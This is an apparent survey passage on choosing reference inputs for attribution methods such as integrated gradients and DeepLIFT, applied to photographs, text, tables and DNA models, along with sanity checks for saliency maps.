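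*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) found the same effect in photographs. With a black reference, integrated gradients did not highlight the black parts of a killer whale. With a reference of any other single colour, the method misses pixels of that colour instead. Another experiment used handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner revealed the answer, from black for 0 to white for 9. The network relied heavily on that corner, but a black reference would have to give it a score of zero in every image of a 0, because the corner is black there.

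The definition assigns a missing feature a score of zero because it shouldn't get credit, but a black pixel isn't missing. These automatic zeros can also distort comparisons between heatmaps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) blamed them for part of an earlier finding that networks with trained and random weights receive similar attributions, because black pixels score zero in both networks.

### What stands for absence in a photograph

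Sturmfels and colleagues compared several references for images. The table adds the mean colour, another common choice:

| Reference | What it treats as absence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Darkness | Black pixels always score zero |
| Mean colour | An average colour everywhere | Pixels close to that colour score close to zero |
| Farthest colour | The opposite extreme for each pixel | The reference contains a crude negative of the photograph |
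| Blurred copy | Loss of fine detail | Smooth areas get little credit |
| Uniform noise | Random colours | Some pixels match the reference by chance |
| Gaussian noise around the photograph | Small random changes | The object may still be recognisable |
| Training photographs | Other content from the same dataset | One photograph is arbitrary, and many take more computation |

The farthest-colour reference sets each colour value to its minimum or maximum, whichever is farther from its value in the photograph, so no pixel can match its reference. But a dark bird on a bright sky becomes a bright bird on a dark sky, so the reference still shows the bird. Sturmfels and colleagues reject it for this reason.

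Blurring removes information in a way that makes sense to people, but it barely changes large areas of one colour, such as the middle of a plain white wall. The scores are therefore biased towards edges and texture, even if the network relies on one of those areas.

If the references are copies of the photograph with Gaussian noise added, the method is close to the version of SmoothGrad that multiplies the gradient by the input. The main differences are that SmoothGrad multiplies by the noisy pixel values instead of the noise alone, and always takes the gradient at the noisy image instead of at random points between it and the photograph. Weak noise hardly changes the network's output, so the scores computed with these references must add up to almost zero.

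Sturmfels and colleagues tested the references on 1,000 photographs by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the logit fell. Training photographs and uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred reference did as well as these when the pixels were removed by blurring them, so the ranking depended partly on the replacement value. When they instead removed a box around each heatmap's centre of mass, all the references did about equally well and only slightly better than random heatmaps, perhaps because objects tend to be in the middle of a photograph.

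Kim and colleagues measured how the reference affects three kinds of path, using 500 ImageNet photographs and the ResNet18 network. The score is again the confidence when adding the top pixels first minus the confidence when removing them first:

| Path | Black | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Coarse to fine | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

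For ordinary integrated gradients, replacing the black reference with a blurred copy nearly doubled the score. The best path beat the straight line by 0.189 with a black reference, but by only 0.010 with a blurred one. Much of the benefit of a more elaborate path may therefore come from making up for a poor reference. Each path also had a different best reference, so the table doesn't support using one reference for every method.

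### Text, tables and recordings

A language network represents each word by a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros as the reference. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the extreme case of an unimportant word. They admit that no real text has this embedding. For their translation network, they kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence and set every other embedding to zero.

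The zero reference gave plausible results on a network that predicts what type of answer a question needs. "How many" scored highly for questions with numerical answers, as expected. The scores also helped identify a mistake, showing that the network treated "charles" as a trigger for predicting a yes-or-no answer.

Another option is the embedding of the padding token, a filler that brings short texts up to a standard length. Unlike a vector of zeros, this embedding represents a token in the network's vocabulary. But many networks skip padding, so the embedding may have received little or no training, and a text made entirely of padding can be as unfamiliar to the network as one made of zeros. With either reference, most points on the line from the reference to the actual text don't correspond to any words.

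In tables of data, zero often has a definite meaning. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of blood sugar, where a level of zero would be fatal. Suppose a model's risk score is R = (x − 5)², where x is the blood sugar level and 5 is healthy. With only one feature, its score is the whole difference between R at the input and R at the reference:

| Patient's level | R | Score against 0 | Score against 5 |
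|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 5 | 0 | −25 | 0 |
| 9 | 16 | −9 | 16 |

With zero as the reference, the fatal level appears irrelevant, and the dangerously high level of 9 appears to protect the patient. The arithmetic is right, because 9 is less dangerous than 0 in this model. But a doctor would almost certainly want a comparison with a healthy level.

The mean of each column is another common reference. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) warns that neither zero nor the mean is always a good choice. If a table codes sex as 0 or 1, for example, the mean is a fraction that no real patient has.

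Using an average as the reference can also make important variables look unimportant for inputs close to that average. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* used the mean as the reference for a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solution circles around two lobes. Near the centre of the system, all three variables showed little importance. The paper also warns that the mean state of a system with many variables may never occur.

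The user can choose a comparison group as the reference instead of an average. In the mortality model described earlier, replacing the general population with other older men changed which features mattered most for a 74-year-old man. Someone has to decide which group is relevant, because the model doesn't determine it.

*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* tried two references for recordings of brain activity. The first, a flat line of zeros, represents the complete absence of a signal. The second, random noise with the mean and variance of the training data, keeps the general statistics of a recording but destroys its patterns over time. Attributions computed against zeros therefore measure what the whole signal contributed, while those computed against noise measure more specifically what its patterns contributed.

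### What makes a reference good

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference for which the network's output is close to zero. The scores then add up to nearly the whole output, so users can read them as shares of it. For example, in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction and all other pairs contributed −3%. If the output at the reference had been far from zero, these percentages would have been misleading.

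Sundararajan and colleagues want the reference to have a near-zero output and also to contain no signal, so that everything visible in the heatmap comes from the input. They point out that a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can give it a score of zero for "elephant". If that photograph were the reference, the heatmap could show traces of the microscope or of the designed change.

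Third, the reference should be an input the network could have received. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a reference within the range of the training data, such as a suitable blurred copy of the input, can keep the line from reference to input within that range.

These requirements conflict. A black image contains no objects, but an ordinary classifier's training data probably didn't include one. A street photograph is realistic and may score close to zero for "dog", but it contains cars and buildings. If it is the reference for a photograph of a dog, the attribution scores also reflect the disappearance of the street.

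A neutral prediction can be defined in more than one way. *FRInGe* (2026) describes a proposal that defines "no information" as maximum entropy, where the network gives every class the same probability. With 1,000 classes, that probability is 0.001, which nearly meets the requirement of a zero output. With two classes, it is 0.5. If the prediction is 0.9, the scores then add up to 0.4 against the maximum-entropy reference and to 0.9 against a reference with zero probability.

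Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, want to drop the requirement that the reference produce a neutral output. They studied DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects and names them. Given a completely black image, DETR still produces boxes and class scores. A classifier's output for a black image is often close to zero because softmax compresses low scores, but box coordinates don't pass through a softmax. Cui and Fan therefore choose the reference from the input alone and accept whatever output it gives.

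This is consistent, because completeness holds for any reference, but part of the output remains unexplained. In the example network with the reference (0.5, 0), the scores account for only half of the output of 1.

Some users may want a reference that contains information. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* mentions references chosen for their meaningful output, such as an example of another class. If a user wants to know why a network chose "leopard" and not "cheetah", it makes more sense to compare the photograph with one of a cheetah than with a black image.

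Cui and Fan allow any reference but prefer an image of zeros, because they consider zero the natural starting point for both people and networks. Whether it is natural for a network depends on how the software encodes the image. Many image networks first subtract the average colour from every photograph, so an input of zeros represents that colour instead of black.

### Adding a constant to every input

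Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned this dependence on encoding into an objection to several methods. Take a unit in the first layer whose weighted sum is w·x + b. Add a constant m to every input in the dataset, and change the unit's bias to b − w·m. The new weighted sum is

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The two changes cancel, so all the activations, outputs and gradients stay the same. Kindermans and colleagues argue that attributions should stay the same too, a property they call *input invariance*.

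In the example network, subtracting 1 from both inputs gives

y = 1 − ReLU(−1 − x₁ − x₂)

The input (1, 1) becomes (0, 0), and y is still 1. If the reference remains (0, 0), it now equals the input, so both scores fall from 0.5 to 0. Gradient × input can even change sign. It gives each feature 0.4 at the old input (0.4, 0.4) but −0.6 at the corresponding new input (−0.6, −0.6), although the output is 0.8 in both cases.

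Kindermans and colleagues tested this on MNIST with pixel values from 0 to 1 in one network and from −1 to 0 in the other. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical heatmaps for the two networks. Gradient × input and integrated gradients with a reference of zeros gave different ones. Integrated gradients did give identical heatmaps when the reference was the lowest pixel value in the data, which is black in both encodings.

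The constant can also be different for each pixel. Kindermans and colleagues wanted gradient × input to produce a hand-drawn cat as the explanation of a digit. They calculated the constant for each pixel like this:

m = (desired score / derivative) − x

Multiplying the derivative by x + m then gives the desired score. The values of m were limited to between −0.3 and 0.3 to keep the digit visible. The cat appeared in the heatmaps from gradient × input and from integrated gradients with either a zero or a uniform black reference.

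The natural reply is that someone who adds m to the input should also add it to the reference. The difference between the two then stays the same, and so do the gradients along the line between them. In the shifted example network, the reference becomes (−1, −1), and both inputs get 0.5 again. For the shift that contains a cat, the correct reference contains the same cat, which cancels when the method subtracts the reference from the input.

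This follows from affine scale invariance, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define for a change of units applied to the input, the reference and the model together. If the inputs change from Fahrenheit to Celsius, a reference of 0 °F must become about −18 °C. Leaving it at 0 would compare the input with a different temperature and so change what the attribution explains.

The reply works for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which let the user set the reference, but not for gradient × input, whose reference is always zero. It also requires the user to know how the data was prepared. Kindermans and colleagues point out that anyone would notice a cat on a handwritten digit, but a similar distortion in an audio or language model could easily go unnoticed.

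A reference calculated from the data moves automatically. PatternAttribution, which calculates its reference from the covariance between inputs and outputs, was unaffected in all the experiments. References taken from the training set have the same advantage if they are prepared in the same way as the input.

### Averaging over many references

*Expected gradients*, from Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, averages integrated gradients over references from the training data. Calculating a full integral for every reference would be slow, so the method samples both the reference and the point on the line:

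1. Draw a random reference x′ from the training data.
2. Draw a random number α between 0 and 1.
3. Calculate (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′).
4. Repeat and average the results.

With enough samples, the scores add up to the output for the input minus the average output for the references. If the three references in the first table are equally likely, the average scores at (1, 1) are 2/9 for x₁ and 5/18 for x₂. They add up to 0.5, which is the difference between the output at (1, 1), which is 1, and the average reference output, which is 0.5.

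As with DeepSHAP, averaging the references first gives a different result. The average reference is (0.5, 0), and its output is also 0.5, so the attributions have the same total, but they are now 1/6 and 1/3.

Expected gradients explains why the output differs from what is typical for the dataset. This is often useful, but it doesn't show what the input contributed compared with its absence. If every photograph in the dataset contains grass, grass may get little credit even if the network's output depends on it.

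With a single reference, a feature that equals its reference value scores zero, and averaging over many references reduces this problem. In the blood sugar model, suppose half of the reference patients have a level of 3 and half have a level of 7, so R is 4 for all of them. A patient at 5 scores 0 when compared with the mean level of 5, but −4 with expected gradients, which correctly reflects that this patient's level carries less risk than the others'. In a linear model, however, a feature at its average value still scores zero, because the positive and negative differences cancel.

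Erion and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data with correlated features. Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures, but usually by a small margin. On one typical measure, expected gradients scored 3.73, integrated gradients 3.67 and the plain gradient 0.10. The 18 measures use the same data and overlap in what they test, so they are weaker evidence than 18 separate experiments.

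Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients needed more samples than integrated gradients for its scores to add up correctly. For images, each point on the line is two photographs overlaid, which is also unlike the training data. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often gives too much importance to irrelevant background. Its own method uses references closer to the input.

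### Weighted, learned and model-specific references

Expected gradients gives every sampled reference the same weight. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) weights each reference by a fitness score and uses six references by default. The attribution scores then account for the difference between the model's output for the photograph and a weighted average of its outputs for the references. If the weights change from one photograph to the next, that average can change too, which makes the heatmaps harder to compare.

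For scores at a hidden layer, Cui and Fan propose using the activations that a black image produces there as the reference, rather than the zero activations implicit in Grad-CAM and LayerCAM. Their reference therefore depends on the network. They then apply integrated gradients to the layers above.

They judge the result by how far the sum of the scores is from the difference in output between the photograph and the black image. On 1,194 photographs, they compared their method with ODAM, a version of LayerCAM for object detectors. These are the average errors for the class probability in DETR:

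| Method | Average error | Total running time |
|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 0.983 | 3 minutes |
| Cui and Fan, earlier layer | 0.271 | 169 minutes |
| Cui and Fan, later layer | 0.029 | 36 minutes |

The large improvement doesn't show that black is a better reference, because integrated gradients would give a small error for almost any reference with enough steps, and Cui and Fan used at least 256. ODAM uses one step and a different implicit reference, so Cui and Fan acknowledge that the comparison isn't strictly appropriate.

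In a second experiment, on VGG, they also tested a version of LayerCAM that keeps negative derivatives. At the last stage, the error was 17.1 for ordinary LayerCAM, 0.87 for this version and 0.13 for their own method. Most of the reduction from 17.1 to 0.13 therefore came from keeping the negative derivatives, which doesn't involve the reference.

*BEE* (2024) instead learns which references work best. It samples references from a mixture of several types and adjusts the mixture to improve the result on a test the user chooses. One version keeps adjusting the mixture while it explains new images. This version outperformed all the methods it was compared with, even when it sampled only eight references per image.

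BEE also found that different tests favour different references. The learned mixture is therefore the best for one test, and another test could lead to a different mixture and a different heatmap for the same prediction. Tuning can raise the score on the chosen test, but the user still has to decide whether the resulting comparison is the one they wanted.

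## References for DNA models: a case of domain knowledge

Researchers who apply attribution to DNA usually know what kind of pattern they are looking for, which helps them choose a reference. DNA is a string of four letters, A, C, G and T. Many stretches of it control how active nearby genes are, rather than coding for proteins. Proteins called *transcription factors* attach to these stretches at short patterns of letters called *motifs*. GATA1, for instance, binds to motifs such as GATAA and GATTA.

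Experiments can measure where a protein binds across a genome, or how accessible each stretch of DNA is to proteins. Researchers train networks to predict these measurements from the DNA sequence alone. They then use attribution to find the motifs that affect the network's predictions, hoping that these motifs also affect binding or accessibility in the cell.

### Four numbers for each letter

The network receives each DNA letter as four numbers. An A is (1, 0, 0, 0), a C is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. In *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models*, Movva, Greenside and colleagues (2019) trained a network on fragments of 145 letters, so its input was a grid of 145 by 4 numbers.

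A reference of all zeros has no letter at any position. It isn't a DNA sequence, and a network trained only on complete sequences has never had to produce a sensible output for it. This affects the scores even in a linear model. Suppose one position adds 2 to the output for an A, nothing for a C or a G, and −1 for a T. Adding 3 to all four weights and subtracting 3 from the bias gives the same output for every real sequence, because exactly one of the four inputs is always 1. But the score for an A against the all-zero reference rises from 2 to 5:

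| Weights for A, C, G, T | Bias | Score for an A, all-zero reference | Score for an A, letter-frequency reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0, −1 | 0 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 5, 3, 3, 2 | −3 | 5 | 1.7 |

The last column uses a reference in which every position is (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3), the average frequencies of the four letters in some background DNA. The differences from the reference are then 0.7 for A, −0.2 for C, −0.2 for G and −0.3 for T. These sum to zero, so a constant added to all four weights cancels.

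The two models agree on every DNA sequence but compute different functions for inputs that aren't DNA, so even integrated gradients, which is implementation invariant, gives them different scores when the reference is all zeros.

### Correcting the gradient

The gradient has the same ambiguity. Its four derivatives at this position are 2, 0, 0 and −1 in one model and 5, 3, 3 and 2 in the other. A mutation raises one of the four inputs by 1 and lowers another by 1, so only the differences between the derivatives matter. All four derivatives are larger by 3 in the second model, but this would matter only if the sum of the inputs changed, which no mutation can do.

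Majdandzic and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this shared amount by subtracting the mean of the four derivatives at each position. The means here are 0.25 and 3.25, and after subtraction both models have 1.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −1.25. In a deep network, the shared amount can vary from position to position, and training does little to control it because the four inputs add up to 1 at every position of every training sequence. It therefore adds noise to the attributions. Majdandzic and colleagues found this noise in a range of genomic networks, and their correction reduced it.

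A reference made of real letters removes the shared amount without a separate correction. If the input has an A where the reference has a T, the position's total score is the multiplier for A minus the multiplier for T, so any amount common to both cancels. This requires adding the scores of all four channels.

Neither remedy makes every point on an integration path realistic. The input halfway between an A and a T is (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), which doesn't encode any letter. Integrated gradients uses the network's derivatives at such points, but DeepLIFT doesn't.

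### Shuffling a sequence

Shrikumar and colleagues report sensible results with two kinds of reference for DNA. One is the letter-frequency reference described above. The other is a set of shuffled copies of the input sequence, with the scores averaged over the copies.

Letter frequencies don't capture the dependence between neighbouring letters. In human DNA, for example, a C followed by a G is much rarer than it would be if the letters were independent. If a shuffle created many new CG pairs, part of the difference in the network's output could come from those pairs instead of the missing motif. The usual solution is a *dinucleotide shuffle*, which preserves the count of each pair of neighbouring letters.

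Take the sequence AGATAACA, which contains the GATA1 word GATAA. Its seven pairs are AG, GA, AT, TA, AA, AC and CA. The sequence can be read as four trips that start and end at A:

- A to G and back
- A to T and back
- A directly to A
- A to C and back

Making the trips in a different order uses the same seven pairs. If we visit C first, then go directly from A to A, then visit T and finally G, we get ACAATAGA. It has the same letters as the original but no longer contains GATAA. An ordinary shuffle of the letters could give AAAAGTCA, which contains the pairs GT and TC, neither of which occurs in the original.

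One shuffle is not enough, because any position where it matches the original automatically scores zero. Here both sequences have an A in the first, third, sixth and eighth positions, two of which belong to GATAA. Another shuffle would match the original at other positions by chance.

A shuffle can also create a motif by accident. If A and T each make up 30% of the letters and C and G each make up 20%, about 27% of random 200-letter sequences contain GATAA. Averaging over many shuffles reduces the effect of both kinds of accident.

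Using shuffled sequences as references also limits what the scores can explain. Suppose a network predicts an accessibility of 5 for a sequence rich in C and G, and an average of 4 for its shuffles, because it has learned that such DNA is usually accessible. The scores then add up to only 1. This is useful to someone looking for motifs, but it hides most of the reason for the prediction. The shuffles differ from one sequence to the next, so two sequences with the same prediction can have scores with different totals.

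### The GATA1 and TAL1 simulation

In real DNA, nobody knows all the motifs that matter. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore made artificial sequences of 200 letters, drawing A and T with probability 0.3 each and C and G with probability 0.2 each. They inserted up to three copies each of the motifs for two transcription factors, GATA1 and TAL1, at random positions. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither.

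They trained one network to answer three yes-or-no questions about each sequence: whether it contains GATA1, whether it contains TAL1, and whether it contains both. For every test sequence, they located the five stretches that best matched each motif and added up the attributions within each stretch. They used the letter-frequency reference for all the methods, including gradient × input and guided backpropagation, and multiplied the guided backpropagation result by the difference from the reference.

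A good method should give TAL1 motifs high scores for the TAL1 question and low scores for the GATA1 question, and stronger matches should score higher. For the "both" question, each motif should score well, and higher when the other is also present.

Guided backpropagation gave TAL1 motifs positive scores for the GATA1 question. For the "both" question, it gave a motif about the same score whether or not the other motif was present. With both guided backpropagation and gradient × input, scores jumped once a match reached a certain strength and then hardly rose for stronger matches. Because of this thresholding problem, a chance word such as CAGTTG, which resembles TAL1's CAGATG, could look unduly important.

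Gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule occasionally missed the joint dependence, giving a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less for the "both" question even though the sequence contained both motifs. The task is a logical "and", which resembles the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), where these methods also credited only one input. DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule had no such misses, whether the rule was used in every layer or only in the fully connected one. Guided backpropagation had none either, but this is less impressive given its false positives for the GATA1 question.

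Even with RevealCancel, a motif's score depended on how many copies the sequence contained, because the copies shared the credit for the motif's presence. An important motif can therefore get a low score when the sequence contains several copies of it.

The simulation suits the letter-frequency reference unusually well because its background letters were drawn independently with those frequencies. The simulation is therefore better evidence about the rules for passing back credit than about which reference to use on a real genome.

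### What researchers use

Shuffles that preserve pairs are common in studies of real DNA. Movva and colleagues used them in 2019 to explain how strongly a fragment activates a gene. In *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* (2025), Hu, Horlbeck and colleagues used 20 shuffles per sequence. Their network, seq2PRINT, predicts footprints, the places where a bound protein shields the DNA from an enzyme that would otherwise cut it.

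Krumwiede, Hollaus and colleagues (2026), in *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon*, also used 20. They studied a stretch of DNA that switches on an antiviral gene when the protein MORC3 is missing. They chose this reference to disrupt the motifs while keeping the pair frequencies.

Rockenbach, Zanini and colleagues (2026) had to adapt the shuffle in *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences*. Their network predicts how active a gene is in oilseed rape, a plant with many nearly identical genes. To stop the network from recognising related genes, they masked the parts that code for proteins, which leaves long gaps in the input. Shuffling the whole sequence would have scattered the gaps among the letters, producing a sequence unlike any in the network's training data. Instead, they made 10 references by shuffling only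 the unmasked stretches and copying the gaps unchanged. The gaps are the same in the input and every reference, so they score exactly zero. The researchers calculated the scores with expected gradients instead of DeepLIFT.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross‐Species Prediction of Transcription Factor Binding by Adversarial Training*, used an all-zero reference with DeepLIFT to explain a network that predicts transcription factor binding. The only reason they give is that the relevant literature suggests it. An all-zero reference is easier to defend if the network was trained on sequences where zeros mean "unknown letter", such as masked sequences, but even then the whole sequence is rarely unknown.

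Each choice makes a different assumption about what should count as absence:

| Reference | What the sequence is compared with | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | No letters at all | Scores can depend on how the network treats inputs that aren't DNA |
| Letter frequencies | An average letter at every position | Ignores which letters tend to be neighbours |
| Pair-preserving shuffles | Sequences of similar composition with their motifs broken up | Gives little credit to composition, and motifs can reappear by chance |
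| Shuffles with gaps kept | The same, with the same parts hidden | Gives the hidden parts no score |

Each of these five DNA studies used one kind of reference throughout, so they don't show how much a different kind would have changed their motifs. Using 20 shuffles instead of 10 makes the average more stable, but it can't help if shuffled sequences are the wrong reference for the question.

Some genetic networks don't take DNA letters as input. DeepGP (Zhu, Ghose and colleagues, 2026, *Multimodal deep learning enhances genomic risk prediction for cardiometabolic diseases*) predicts a person's risk of disease from a long list of dosages, the number of copies of each genetic variant the person carries. Shuffling this list would make no sense, because each position belongs to a particular variant.

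A natural reference for genotype data is the mean genotype, the average dosage of each variant in the population. If a variant is found on 30% of chromosomes, its mean dosage is 0.6. Nobody carries 0.6 copies, but the comparison with an average person is clear. A dosage of zero is less natural because it depends on which version of the variant the software counts. If the software counted the other version, zero copies would become two, while the mean would become 1.4 and still describe the same population.

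Zhu and colleagues compared DeepLIFT's scores with a standard statistic that tests each variant separately for an association with the disease. For coronary artery disease, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.03 across all variants with at least a weak association, but 0.71 among those that passed the usual strict threshold. Some strongly associated variants still had low scores. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such a variant may contribute less to the prediction once the network has accounted for correlated variants and other features.

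### From scores to motifs

Attributions for one sequence show which letters mattered there. To find motifs used across a genome, researchers often run a program called TF-MoDISco on the scores of many sequences. It works in three steps:

1. Find short stretches with unusually high or low scores, called *seqlets*.
2. Align similar seqlets and group them into clusters.
3. Average the scores in each cluster, position by position, to get a motif.

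Researchers can then look up the motif in a database of known ones. Hu and colleagues used up to a million seqlets and found 106 motifs. Many were already known, including some in which two proteins bind side by side. Several had no clear match in the database, although the network associated them with strong footprints.

The result also depends on which output the scores explain. Seq2PRINT predicts a grid of footprints, but DeepLIFT needs a single number, so Hu and colleagues added up the footprint scores for either a whole region or one footprint. Explaining the whole region highlighted motifs throughout it. When they explained a single footprint, DeepLIFT highlighted the motif directly beneath it and a neighbouring motif for another protein, which suggests that the two proteins may bind together.

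Zhang and colleagues found that the motifs from TF-MoDISco matched known motifs less well than the patterns they read directly from the filters in the network's first layer. They suspect that they gave the program too few sequences. The all-zero reference is another possible cause, because it can lead to high scores for letters that don't matter, but their comparison can't separate the two explanations.

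Masking causes a different problem, because its long runs of zero scores prevented Rockenbach and colleagues from running TF-MoDISco on whole sequences. They instead analysed regions of 100 letters near the start and end of the genes, using only genes that were visible in the region. Their scores also rose and fell every 15 letters. The network's pooling windows overlap, so some positions feed more units than others and tend to get higher scores. No choice of reference would remove this pattern, so they smoothed it out before comparing groups of genes.

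### Mutating each letter in turn

A *mutation scan* avoids the choice of reference. It replaces each letter with each of the three alternatives and records how the network's output changes. This is occlusion for DNA, with the advantage that every altered input is a valid sequence. Movva and colleagues describe a common version, which scores each letter by the largest of its three effects.

The scan is slow because a fragment of 145 letters needs 435 extra runs of the network, while DeepLIFT with 20 shuffles needs only 20 backward passes. The difference is much larger for Enformer, which reads 196,608 letters at a time, so a full scan of one input would take almost 590,000 runs.

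Mutation scans also miss motifs that can replace each other. Movva and colleagues give the example of two neighbouring motifs, either of which is enough to activate a gene. Damaging one has no effect while the other is intact, so both appear unimportant, like the two inputs of the example network under occlusion. A shuffled reference usually contains neither motif, so DeepLIFT can divide the credit between them.

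Krumwiede and colleagues studied an extreme case, a stretch of DNA containing seven nearly identical copies of a 192-letter unit, with 45 binding sites in total for a protein called PU.1. They ran a mutation scan with Enformer, but made each change in all seven copies at once so that unchanged copies couldn't compensate. This took only 576 mutants. They applied DeepLIFT to a different network, so their study doesn't directly compare DeepLIFT with the mutation scan.

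Laboratory experiments gave stronger evidence than agreement between two calculations would have. Krumwiede and colleagues replaced the PU.1 motifs in a copy of the repeat, and in another test put 35 of the motifs in an unrelated sequence. They conclude that the cluster of motifs is necessary and sufficient for the DNA's effect.

When the network's predictions for mutants disagree with laboratory results, the network may be wrong even if an attribution describes it correctly. Hu and colleagues tested their network by scrambling the DNA motifs of the protein CTCF and comparing the predicted changes in the footprints with the changes in cells after CTCF was removed. The correlation was 0.93 for the average over many sites, but the median for individual sites was 0.66. An explanation of a single site may therefore be a less reliable guide to the biology than a motif averaged over thousands of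 sites, whatever the reference.

Researchers can also add motifs instead of destroying them. Rockenbach and colleagues inserted known motifs at different positions around the start and end of genes and recorded how the predicted activity changed. As controls, they inserted scrambled versions of the same motifs and random sequences of the same length, and subtracted their effects. Motifs of the plant GATA family raised the predicted activity in a way that depended on their position. This agrees with earlier laboratory work, in which these motifs activated genes if they lay within 500 letters after the start of the gene.

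## Experiments on whether the scores track the model

An attribution is faithful if it describes the network correctly. Laboratory experiments can show whether a network's predictions about DNA are right, but not whether an attribution is faithful. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody knows the correct attribution for a real network, so researchers test it indirectly. They randomize the network's weights and see whether the heatmap changes, remove the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the output changes, or set up a case where they already know what the network should rely on.

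### Randomizing the weights

A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so an explanation of what it has learned must depend on them. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a heatmap for a trained network, replaced the top layer's weights with random numbers, and computed the heatmap again. They repeated this for each layer down to the bottom, leaving the layers above randomized. They divided the Inception v3 network into 17 blocks, which gave 17 new heatmaps for each photograph.

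| Method | What happened to the heatmap |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed |
| Gradient × input and integrated gradients | The object stayed visible, but the signs became unrelated to the original ones |
| Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the test and that the two guided methods fail. But Grad-CAM's result depends on how similarity is measured. Under SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch, its heatmaps stayed about as similar to the originals as the guided methods' heatmaps did.

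With gradient × input and integrated gradients, the shape of a bird was still recognisable in the maps for one photograph after several blocks had lost their trained weights. But the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the randomization began. Someone looking at the map could easily miss that it no longer carried any information about which pixels raised the output.

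The bird remains visible because both methods multiply by the input. This multiplication also preserves the shape of a digit on a black background, whatever the weights are. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues confirmed that the multiplication carries the input's structure into the heatmap. They also ran the test on text and found that the conclusions from images don't transfer directly.

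Some structure appears even without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed an untrained network that slides one filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. A one-dimensional example is a row of six pixels with values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, and a filter that computes ReLU(2 × this pixel − the next pixel). The output is positive everywhere except at the jump, where 2 × 1 − 5 is negative and the ReLU gives zero. The derivatives of the sum with respect to the four middle pixels are 1, −1, 2 and 1. The −1 and 2 belong to the pixels on either side of the jump, so the gradient marks the edge even though the network is untrained.

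Judging a heatmap by eye is therefore risky. Adebayo and colleagues show that some heatmaps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird may take it as proof that the network recognised the bird.

The second test used a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM gave clearly different heatmaps for this network than for one trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation changed too, but it still gave positive scores to most of each digit, so its heatmaps looked like sensible explanations. The scores from gradient × input and integrated gradients again changed sign but kept the shape of the digit.

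### Why some backward passes ignore the top layers

Adebayo and colleagues didn't test DeepLIFT, but Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) did in *When Explanations Lie*, along with many other methods that change the rules of the backward pass. Deconvolution, guided backpropagation, PatternAttribution and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation gave nearly the same heatmap after the weights in the top layers of VGG-16 were randomized. DeepLIFT was the only modified backward pass they tested whose heatmap changed as it should.

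They also found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code for guided backpropagation. The bug kept the heatmaps identical even when the randomization reached the early layers, so the original result was too extreme. Guided backpropagation still fails when only the later layers, which decide between the classes, are random.

For relevance propagation, the explanation is mathematical. The *z⁺ rule*, a popular variant, passes credit only along positive contributions. Each unit divides its credit among the units below in positive shares. Suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 0.7 of its credit to the first unit below and 0.3 to the second, and the second passes 0.4 and 0.6. The table follows the credit down when all of it starts at one unit or the other:

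| Layers passed | Starting at the first unit | Starting at the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 and 0.300 | 0.400 and 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.583 and 0.417 | 0.556 and 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.572 and 0.428 | 0.570 and 0.430 |

If the two units at the top stand for "cat" and "dog", their explanations are almost identical after five layers. Each layer mixes the credit a little more, and nothing separates it again. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of matrices without negative entries nearly always behaves like this, so the top layers can only change the heatmap's overall strength, a difference that disappears when software scales the colours.

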